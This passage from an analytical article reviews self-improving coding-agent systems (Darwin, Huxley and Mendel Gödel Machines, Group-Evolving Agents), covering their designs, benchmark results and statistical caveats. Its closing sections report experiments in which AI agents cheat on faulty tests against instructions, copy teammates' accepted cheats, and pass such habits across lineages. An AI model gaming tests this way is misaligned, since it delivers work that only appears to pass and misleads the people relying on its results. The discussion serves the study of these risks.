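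OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by 16 April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. It used the same foundation model, so an automated search had produced a scaffold about as good as one that people had designed.

The gains carried over to other models unevenly. On SWE-bench, the best agent beat the first one by 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 10 with o3-mini. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini, barely beat the first one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.3% against 32.0%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (36.8% against 35.6%). These Polyglot figures hardly support general improvements, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence. Better evidence is that the best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed for that benchmark.

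A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of the 80 children, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on sixty tasks at $350, so testing the 41 working children would cost over $14,000. Testing therefore probably accounts for most of the total, which helps explain why variants of the system that produced fewer working children cost only about $10,000 per run.

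All these scores come from agents using models released in 2024 and early 2025. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, to write the edits in both runs and to solve the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks. Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, but the results don't show what coding agents can do at the end of that year. The paper acknowledges that newer models do well on these benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so the same search might also find less to improve today.

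### The lineage of the best agent

Six edits separate the first agent from the best one in the SWE-bench run:

1. The agent checks whether its repair is empty or changes only test files, and if so tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The viewing tool can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. The `str_replace` command replaces the old edit command.
4. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
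5. The agent produces up to three candidate repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a model to pick the best.
6. Each new attempt can draw on the earlier repairs and their test results, and the agent asks a model to choose only if the best candidates have equal scores.

These are sensible engineering changes, but people contributed more to them than the list shows. The first, fourth and fifth edits deal with empty repairs, overlong conversations and unreliable answers, and the designers had written goals for all three problems. o1 could have reached the same ideas from a failed task, so the match does not prove that they came from those goals. The first agent's code already had functions for running existing tests, scoring the reports and breaking ties, and the fifth edit mostly connected these to the agent's main routine.

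The third edit produced version 24, and many later agents in the archive descend from it. The separate Polyglot run, which started with the same simple tools, also produced a `str_replace` command and repeated attempts that use earlier test results. The two runs shared some improvements perhaps because the first agent's weaknesses were so obvious.

The best agent descends from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. Under SICA's rule, neither could have had children. Sakana AI developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The company's account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits such weaker ancestors with features that led to large gains in their descendants.

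Chance may explain at least part of this. The outer loop tests each agent once, and the model's answers vary from run to run. Rong He estimates that chance alone could give the score difference between a parent and an equally good child a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. An agent that scored only a few points below its parent may therefore have been no worse. Keeping it would still have been useful as protection against an unlucky test, rather than because a worse agent had a hidden advantage.

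### Taking the system apart

Zhang and colleagues also ran three variants, each of which changes one part of the system. Such tests are called ablations.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made little progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. This variant is a linear system with an unusually weak gate, since a new child replaces its parent whenever it can still edit code, even if its score is lower. A bad edit therefore stays until a later one repairs it. A linear system that accepted only better-scoring children would probably have done better, so the 23.0% result doesn't show that linear systems are weak in general.

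The variant that always edits the best agent, as SICA does, is a fairer comparison, and it reached 39.7%. Most of the difference between 23.0% and 50.0% thus comes from being able to return to the best version so far, which a backup would also allow. One can attribute the remaining ten points to branching, in which agents other than the best may also produce successors.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and the best scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result was not a fluke. On SWE-bench, where a run costs thousands of dollars, each figure comes from a single run. The variants ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, but the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

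### Who proposes, who edits and who selects

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, three parties share the work of noticing an agent's faults, deciding what to change and making the change, although the term "self-improving agent" suggests that one agent does it all. Zhang and colleagues write in the body of the paper that each parent analyses its own test logs and proposes the next feature. According to their appendix, however, o1 does both, because they found it better at reasoning than the other models they could use. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do both itself.

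The o1 step is also fixed, and people wrote its instructions. Besides the failure, the prompt contains design advice, such as that tools should work in any project and that the code should not contain loops that could run forever. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this handcrafted step a bottleneck in *Hyperagents*, a later paper with the same first author. They tried the original system on a different task, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and its median score over five runs was 0.0. After they rewrote the step by hand for that task, the median rose to 0.59. The first agent had failed partly because its answers were in the wrong format, so not all of the improvement reflects better judgement about papers. Still, people had to change an important part of the system before it could improve much outside coding.

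Within coding, it is less clear how much the diagnosis contributes. Rong He tested whether edits tend to fix the failure that prompted them. The outer loop picks the failed task at random, so the other tasks the parent failed provide a fair comparison. Across 145 edits from six runs of the system and two of its variants, children solved the task behind the edit in 8.3% of cases and the parent's other failed tasks in 11.6%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the test would have had an 89% probability of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points for the task behind the edit.

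This does not make the diagnosis useless. The prompt asks o1 for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would produce the same result. But which failure o1 is given seems to matter little. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures from two projects with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Edits based on the designers' own goals did no better than those based on o1's diagnoses. In the three SWE-bench runs, both kinds changed the score by about a third of a point on average.

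The parent writes the code and makes real choices in doing so, but the average improvement is modest. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the SWE-bench run let the child solve about seven that its parent had failed and made it fail about six that its parent had solved. The average gain was 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.2, so many children were worse than their parents and a few were much better.

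Much therefore depends on the outer loop, which selects which of these children become parents. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, this loop has its own file, `DGM_outer.py`, separate from the agent's main file, `coding_agent.py`. They say they kept the loop fixed because letting the system revise it too could require far more computing power.

Rong He simulated the SWE-bench run to see how far selection alone could take the system. The simulated edits had an average true effect of zero and were as likely to harm an agent as to help it, while the outer loop's rules for picking parents and storing children stayed the same. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection can produce this result because children inherit much of their parents' advantage. A parent's ten-point lead over another agent becomes a lead of about 6.5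 points for its children. The simulation took its spread of edit effects, failure rate and noise from the real run, so some resemblance was inevitable. It shows that selection among undirected edits would have been enough to reach the real run's score, but not that this is what happened.

### What the fixed editor implies for the word "self"

In the variant that reached 39.0%, the first agent writes every edit, and the improved versions write none. For example, if version 12 is the parent, the first agent opens version 12's code, makes the change that o1 proposes, and saves the result as a child. Everything else stays the same, including the archive and the rule for picking parents. The agents still get better.

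This variant rose by 19 points from the starting score of 20.0%, while the full system rose by 30. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on improved agents revising themselves. That part is better described as one unchanging agent producing a population of others and the outer loop selecting among them, much as in Meta Agent Search, where the designing agent also stays the same.

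Even this description assumes that a new scaffold makes a new agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in both the full system and the variant. If we identify an agent by the weights of its foundation model, the same agent did all the editing in both runs, and the experiment removed only the use of improved scaffolds for editing, not self-editing itself.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining 11 points to improvements that build on each other, since they assume that better coding agents are also better at revising themselves. If that were right, edits by stronger parents should raise the score more. Rong He found in the logs that the gain from an edit did not grow with the parent's score and tended to shrink along a lineage. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

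This explanation is especially hard to apply to the Polyglot run, because each agent used o3-mini to take the tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its own code. A Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the quality of the next edit depends on how well it works with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Self-editing did increase the share of children that worked at all. By Rong He's count, 49% of attempts in the full SWE-bench run produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent wrote every edit. Between the first and second halves of each run, the rate rose from 43% to 55% in the full system and fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor. A likely reason is that the first agent can edit only by overwriting whole files, which becomes riskier as the code grows longer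 and more complicated.

More working children give the outer loop more candidates to choose from, which could raise the best score even if no single edit became better. But self-editing alone does not produce more working children. In the variant without an archive, each agent also edited its own code, and only 32.5% of the children worked, the same share that Zhang and colleagues report for the fixed editor. Those agents had hardly improved, so they had no better tools to edit with.

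Some of the 11 points may also be luck. In Rong He's simulations, the middle 90% of runs ended with a best score between 37% and 65% for the full system and between 31% and 59% for the fixed editor. The real results, 50% and 39%, both fall within both ranges. The difference in the share of working children is firmer evidence because it is based on hundreds of attempts rather than the single best agent of each run.

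"Self" is thus most accurate for the third step of the loop, where a version edits a copy of its own code. Judging by the logs, this seems to help mainly by keeping more of the children working. Even then, any improvement is in the child, not in the stored parent.

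## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: an agent is judged by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both favour parents with high test scores, which makes sense only if agents that score well also have good descendants. Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, found that this assumption holds only weakly. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, keeps the same kind of archive as the Darwin Gödel Machine but chooses parents by the test results of whole clades, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. They took the idea of the clade from the biologist Julian Huxley, to whom the system's name refers.

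### How well a score predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems and examined the finished trees. For each agent, they recorded the highest score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then correlated this score with the measure the system uses to choose parents, which for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine is the agent's own score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicts the best descendant's score perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

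| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions that are based on more tests. Squaring them shows that an agent's own score accounts for 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its best descendant is.

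The last row uses the share of tests that an agent's descendants passed. Wang and colleagues excluded the agent and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the best descendant wasn't predicted from its own results. The row therefore shows how well an agent's other branches predict its best descendant, which requires the agent to have at least two children.

The table is less conclusive than it looks, because each row comes from a different tree. That is why SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine have different correlations even though both use the agent's own score as the predictor. Wang and colleagues do not report how well an agent's own score would have predicted in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree, so some of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage may come from the tree. A score based on a few dozen tasks is also an imprecise measure of skill, so it would predict descendants'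 performance poorly even if skill itself predicted it well. Pooling a clade's tests gives a larger sample, which alone could make the pooled score a better predictor.

Other experiments also find a partial mismatch between an agent's own score and those of its descendants. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), where language-model agents develop training algorithms, the search kept three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the parent with the highest score at the time was not the one with the strongest eventual descendant. Random choice would miss that parent in about 14 rounds. But when the parents were compared in pairs, the lower-scoring parent had the stronger eventual descendant in 26 of 50 cases, so the scores predicted the order no better than chance.

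Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran a more direct test with four groups of four agents. They used the same editing procedure to make three children from each agent. The highest-scoring parent did not have the children that improved most on average in any of the groups, but this would happen by chance about 32% of the time. A parent's lucky score also makes its children's improvement look smaller. Existing rules for choosing parents, which rely on scores, picked the most improvable parent 59.5% and 55.7% of the time in the two groups tested on coding, compared with 25% for a random choice. On banking tasks, the figures were 17.5% and 8.8%. The score seems to be of some use as a guide, though limited, at least for coding agents.

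### Clade metaproductivity and its estimate

Wang and colleagues call an agent's potential to lead to good descendants its clade metaproductivity, or CMP. Suppose that the system edits agent *a* now and then continues its search until the budget runs out. At the end, someone takes the best agent in *a*'s clade, which includes *a* itself. The CMP of *a* is the expected quality of that final agent:

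```
CMP(a) = E[ U( best final agent in the clade of a ) ]
```

U is the average success rate on the tasks. CMP measures the success rate that a clade reaches, not how much it improves. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and never has a better descendant has a higher CMP than one that solves 20% and whose best descendant solves 50%.

Nobody can compute this number during a search, since it depends on agents that do not exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests already run:

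```
estimate(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / all tests run in the clade of a
```

Suppose agent P passes 12 of 20 tests and its only child passes 3 of 20. P's estimate is 15/40, or 0.375. Agent Q passes 8 of 20, but its two children pass 14 and 15 of 20, so its estimate is 37/60, or 0.617. Between the two, the system edits Q next, although P's own score is higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make P about four times as likely as Q to become a parent, because P has a better score and fewer children.

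Q's children are also candidates. They have no descendants yet, so their estimates equal their scores, 0.70 and 0.75, and both rank above Q. Whenever an agent's estimate is higher than its own score, at least one of its children must rank above it, because the estimate is a weighted average of that score and the children's estimates. Wang and colleagues argue that a modest ancestor can be valuable if its descendants keep improving, but a strict ranking by estimate would never put such an ancestor first. The estimate mainly demotes agents like P, whose descendants have done badly.

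The system still sometimes picks an ancestor with a modest record because it uses Thompson sampling instead of a strict ranking. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the passes and failures so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide after few tests and narrow after many, so the system mostly picks agents with strong records but occasionally tries those with few tests.

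In this case the draw for agent *a* comes from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate:

```
draw(a) ~ Beta( τ × (1 + passes in clade), τ × (1 + failures in clade) )
τ = total budget / remaining budget
```

At the start τ is 1, and with these settings Q's draw would exceed P's about 99% of the time, but it would be the highest of all five agents' draws less than 10% of the time. As the budget shrinks, τ grows and the range of likely draws narrows. When a tenth of the budget is left, τ is 10 and the draws stay close to the estimates, so the search explores less.

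### Making new agents and testing old ones

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine run each new child through a batch of tests as soon as it is created. Wang and colleagues point out that a child that fails nine tasks in a row still gets more tests, while a more promising older agent gets none. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine treats editing and testing as separate actions, and each test is one agent attempting one task.

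After N tests, the system makes a new agent if the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, and otherwise runs another test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800, so the number of tests per new agent rises as the run goes on.

To choose an agent to edit, the system draws from the clades' records as above. To choose one to test, it makes the same kind of draw from each agent's own passes and failures, so agents that do well get more tests. Agents with more tests also have more weight in the clade estimates, which pool the results. If one member of a clade has passed 30 of 40 tests and another 2 of 10, the estimate is 0.64, whereas the plain average of their success rates is 0.475. This weighting moves the estimate some way towards the success rate of the clade's best agent, which is what CMP is meant to capture.

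It also limits how much one bad child can lower its parent's estimate. In the example, P's child took 20 tests. If the child had failed its first five and the system had then stopped testing it, P's estimate would be 12/25, or 0.48, instead of 0.375.

Treating edits and tests as separate actions also makes it easier to run many at once, since each processor can start a new one as soon as it finishes the last. But easy tasks tend to finish first, which biases an agent's early results upward. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their pass rates dropped quickly. The bias took about 50 tests to almost disappear. In a run with 800 tests and about 55 agents, the average agent gets around 15.

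### Imitating a Gödel machine

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions without searching for proofs. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts, and earlier agents earn nothing.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
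- Proofs use up none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

They also assume a known, finite budget and a machine whose axioms include full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the Gödel machine bases each decision only on a parent, its newest child and the remaining budget. It either accepts the child as the next parent or keeps the current one, and at the end it must return one of the last two agents. Every later agent descends from the one it chooses, so the expected quality of the final result is the chosen agent's CMP. Picking the agent with the higher CMP is therefore the best possible decision. In a tie, the machine keeps the parent.

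The theorem's assumptions leave out two difficulties of Schmidhuber's original problem: rewards count during self-improvement, and searching for proofs takes time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that does useful work or causes damage while it improves. It also doesn't count the resources used for testing, because the machine is given the quality of each agent, whereas the experiments limit the number of test runs.

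The theorem relies on the expected best result of a future search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this with a weighted average of past results, and no proof shows how close the estimate is. The theorem also assumes a Gödel machine with one current version at a time. It therefore justifies using CMP to choose between a parent and its child, but it does not show that ranking every agent in a branching archive by CMP is optimal.

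### Results on coding benchmarks

Wang and colleagues gave each system the same first agent and up to 800 tests. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a larger Qwen3-Coder model wrote the edits and a smaller one solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
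| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.67%. The Darwin Gödel Machine came second with 53.33% and needed 2.38 times as much computing time. SICA scored 50% using less than half the test budget, because it repeatedly exceeded the model's context limit after 360 tests.

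The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32, a difference that could easily be luck. The saving in time is much larger, but the new way of running edits and tests in parallel probably explains a good part of it. The two systems differ in how they choose parents, allocate tests and run work in parallel, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the clade estimate contributed.

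In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, and separately scored the 207 that are not in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of these, compared with 34.8% for the first agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people. The gain over the first agent suggests that the improvements were not specific to the tasks used in the search. The lead over SWE-agent is a single task, so the result supports the term "human-level" in the paper's title for this benchmark, but not a claim of better-than-human performance.

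In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, another group (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the system as a baseline, with a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a budget of 200 tests. The system raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% on the SWE-bench subset and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. But the agent from the Polyglot run did not transfer well to a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where it solved 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% for the first agent.

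### Credit for what others become

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each test of an agent also counts towards the estimates of all its ancestors. An agent's estimate can therefore rise or fall while its code stays the same. The first agent's clade is the whole archive, so its estimate is the pass rate over all the tests in the run.

The system uses descendants' results only to choose parents. When the search ends, it returns a single agent, chosen by that agent's own test results and adjusted for how many tests it has had. P might therefore be a better agent to use than Q even if it is a worse parent.

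Whether Q deserves credit for its children's scores depends on why they did well. Q may be good at editing code, or its scaffold may be easy to extend, in which case another child of Q will probably benefit too. But the children might have done well because of a lucky edit, such as the addition of a search tool that Q lacks. A third child would start from Q's code, without that tool, so it wouldn't benefit from the edit. The estimate would be 0.617 in both cases because it measures how well the members of a clade performed, not what they inherited from Q.

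## Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine: branches learn from one another

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines can pick any agent in the archive as a parent, but the edit uses only that parent's code and test logs. If an agent in another branch has already overcome the same weakness, that solution is unavailable to the parent. Group-Evolving Agents (February 2026) and the Mendel Gödel Machine (August 2026) let branches learn from one another.

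### Choosing two parents at once

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue that isolated branches waste much of what a search discovers, because a useful tool often disappears along with the branch that produced it. Their system keeps an archive but edits agents in groups, which had two members in the experiments. The outer loop chooses each group's members based on how well they perform and how unusual their successes are.

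The loop represents each agent as a row of ones and zeros that shows which test tasks it solved. It compares two rows by their cosine distance, which is 0 if the agents solved exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it, and its rank depends on

```
score = performance × √novelty
```

In an invented example, agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.09, while agent B solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.25. Each agent's score is its success rate times the square root of its novelty. A scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and B scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so B ranks higher. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance too easily.

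The two agents with the highest scores become the parents. This selection is deterministic, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives nearly every agent some chance of being selected in each round. The ranking still changes over time, because a parent loses novelty when its children solve the same tasks.

### What the parents share

For each parent, the outer loop collects four things:

- the edits that the parent's scaffold has received so far
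- the parent's attempted solution to one randomly chosen task that it failed
- the full log of that attempt, including every use of a tool
- the test result

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes changes and each parent writes them into a copy of its own code, but here o1 receives the pooled material from both parents. Two parents produce two children, each a copy of one parent's code with changes based on the experience of both.

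*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) calls this "crossover between different branches", after the exchange of genetic material in biology. The comparison is loose, since no program cuts up two codebases and joins the pieces. But the shared material includes the other parent's edits, so a child can end up with a close copy of a tool from another branch.

### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

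Weng and colleagues let each system make 60 children on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through.

| Benchmark | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The change of model may explain part of the rise from the first agent, though not the gap between the two systems. The SWE-bench row has a different problem, because only the top agents took all 500 tasks and the others took 60. A score of 56.7% is 34 tasks out of 60 and can't come from 500 tasks, while 71.0% is 355 out of 500 and can't come from 60. The two best agents were therefore probably tested on different numbers of tasks. The lower-ranked agents are safer to compare because their scores all fit 60 tasks. The third-best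 agent scored 63.3% with group evolution and 48.3% without it, and the fifth-best scored 58.3% and 45.0%.

Weng and colleagues also traced nine important tools through both runs. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five of them. Other agents in its archive had found the remaining four, but the best agent did not descend from those agents. With group evolution, the best agent had eight of the nine.

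"Group-Evolving Agents" reports that 17 earlier agents contributed to its best agent, compared with nine for the best agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because each round of group evolution can add two contributors to an agent's history instead of one. The combined counts for the five best agents are more informative. With group evolution, the top five had 18 contributors between them, only one more than the best agent alone, so sharing had given them almost the same history. The Darwin Gödel Machine's top five had 16, seven more than its best agent alone.

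In another test, Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's scaffold and paired the agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the damaged agent took an average of 1.4 rounds to repair itself, compared with 5.0 when it had only its own logs. Gödel Agent sometimes stopped for good after damaging its own improvement module, and a healthy neighbour could help in such a case.

### Three kinds of edit in the Mendel Gödel Machine

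The Mendel Gödel Machine uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing which agents to edit and test, but Liu and colleagues changed the evidence behind each edit. An agent may fail a task because of a flaw in its scaffold or some peculiarity of the task, and one log is often not enough to tell which. The archive already contains many other logs, so the system can compare them without running extra tests.

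| Kind of edit | Evidence | Agent that the system edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One agent's failed attempt at one task | That agent |
| Reaction-norm mutation | One agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them failed | That agent |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Two agents' attempts at the same task, at least one of them failed | The one that failed, or the one with the better record if both failed |

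In biology, a reaction norm is the pattern of traits that one genotype produces across different environments. When all three kinds of edit are possible, the system picks the first kind 10% of the time and each of the other two 45%.

In a cross-lineage edit, the usual selection rule picks one agent, and the system looks for a second agent that has tried the same task. If the first agent solved the task and the second did not, the system edits the second, so the parent can be an agent that the selection rule did not pick. The parent reads the successful agent's log, works out what that agent did differently, and writes its own version of the behaviour. It does not copy the successful agent's source files.

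Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparisons might help. Suppose a scaffold has 100 features, each right or wrong, and every task depends on five of them. If an agent fails a task because one of the five is wrong, an editor that picks one of them at random finds the fault 20% of the time. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, the fault must be among the features that both tasks depend on. On average, the two tasks share 1 + 4²/99, or about 1.16, features, so picking one of these at random finds the fault at least 86% of the time. Another agent's success on the same task can similarly rule out some explanations.

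The model assumes that the failures share a cause and that the foundation model can identify it. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in coding but is weaker at general reasoning, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 41.7% on SWE-bench and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 40.0%, a difference of only one task out of 60.

### What the cross-lineage edit contributes

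With the smaller Qwen3.6 model and the same number of tests, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% on the SWE-bench subset, solving three more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its lead on Polyglot was much larger and remained on the full benchmark, where its best agent solved 210 of 225 tasks. The same agent solved 26.7% of the SWE-bench Pro subset on which the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had done worse than the first agent.

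Liu and colleagues then removed each of the new kinds of edit in turn:

| Kinds of edit available | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|
| One trajectory only (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| One trajectory, or one agent on several tasks | 74.6% |
| One trajectory, or another lineage on the same task | 79.7% |
| All three | 93.2% |

Removing the cross-lineage edit lowered the score by 18.6 points, while removing the multi-task edit lowered it by 13.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cross-lineage edit is more important. But adding only that edit to the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score by just 1.8 points, and adding only the multi-task edit lowered it by 3.3. Either the two edits work far better together than separately, or luck accounts for much of the pattern. Luck is a serious possibility because there were few independent runs, a limit Liu and colleagues attribute to cost. The system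 also chose the final agents on little evidence, using only 16 tests for the agent from the run without cross-lineage edits and 14 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent.

The best Polyglot agent, version 16, is three edits away from the first agent. Version 2 is told to read the existing code and tests before writing anything. Version 9 first lists the exact names, parameters and error messages that the tests require, and version 16 runs the tests and tries again up to five times. Only version 2 came from a cross-lineage edit. If the versions are numbered in order of creation, the first agent could have learned only from version 1, its own child, so this edit is weak evidence that distant branches can help each other.

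A later edit in the same run is a clearer example. Version 6, a descendant of version 2, solved a JavaScript exercise that version 2 had failed, and so did version 8, further down the same branch. The system then showed version 8's attempt to an agent in a separate branch that began with version 3. The resulting child, version 15, also solved the exercise. It had learned to treat tests as an exact contract and match their names, expected values and error messages. This transfer did not lead to the best agent, version 16, which does not descend from version 15.

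### A version with two sources

The smallest history of this kind has four versions. Versions 2 and 3 are children of version 1, and version 4 is a copy of version 2 edited using version 3's log.

```
1 ─┬─ 2 ────── 4      solid line: code
   └─ 3 ┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┘      dotted line: experience
```

This is a network, because two paths lead from version 1 to version 4. The lineage of version 4 is 1, 2, 4 if we follow the code, and 1, 3, 4 if we follow the experience that prompted its last edit. Including every source gives all four versions, but they do not form a chain, because neither 2 nor 3 comes from the other. Philosophers discuss a related case, fusion, in which two individuals become one, though here both sources also remain in the archive.

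The two systems record ancestry differently. Liu and colleagues attach a child only to the agent whose code it inherits, so version 4 belongs to the clade of version 2 but not to that of version 3. Weng and colleagues also count agents that contributed experience as ancestors, which would make version 3 an ancestor of version 4.

The choice affects which agents the search develops further. Suppose version 3 passes 10 of 20 tests and version 4 passes 16 of 20. If version 4 counted as a descendant of version 3, version 3's clade estimate would be 26/40, or 0.65. Under the Mendel Gödel Machine's rule, it stays at 0.50, so version 3 gets no credit for version 4's success, even if version 4 succeeded because of version 3's experience.

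The same ambiguity makes a change in values harder to trace. Suppose the four versions report a failed test at these rates (again invented):

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a failed test | 80% | 80% | 50% | 55% |

The drift from version 1 to version 4 is 25 points on either path. Along the code path, it all seems to happen in the last edit. Along the experience path, the rate had already fallen in version 3, and version 4 may have picked up the habit there. Someone who checked only the code might go back to version 2 and leave version 3 in the archive, where other agents could still learn from it. Deleting version 3 and its code descendants would not fix version 4 either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) identifies this as the central difficulty with retained experience: people have to find and correct unsafe dependencies without losing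 the useful things agents have learned.

### Habits as well as skills

An agent's log records how it works, including any shortcuts it takes. The cross-lineage edit uses a passing attempt as the example to follow, but the agent may have passed by cheating. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured whether such shortcuts spread between branches.

The best evidence that they could comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams and networks, not archives, and none edited its own scaffold. Each agent worked on a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special code to satisfy a test and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

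In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer marked all but one of 172 cheats as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

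Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. The label may act as permission to cheat, and the cheat supplies a working method where every honest solution fails. An archive could provide both the permission and the method, since its scores record which attempts passed and its logs record how they passed.

It is less clear whether the habit would last. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A new version in an archive also starts without its parent's conversation, so a habit should last only if something written down carries it. Group-Evolving Agents passes on much more than notes, including full logs and edits, and an edit can turn a habit into a permanent instruction.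 *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheating spread between coding agents through shared code and memory, and in some chains persisted after the agent that introduced it had left.

Skills and habits can also be hard to separate. Version 15 learned to match the tests exactly, which is sensible when the tests are correct. On one of Vaid's problems, the same practice might encourage an agent to satisfy the faulty test instead of reporting it, though nobody has tried this.

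Scaffold edits can also weaken a habit. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate of cheating on 38 test cases fell from 55% to 39% and then 32% along one lineage, although the grade used for selection did not measure cheating. With so few cases, the exact rates are uncertain, and the experiment does not identify which edits caused the drop.

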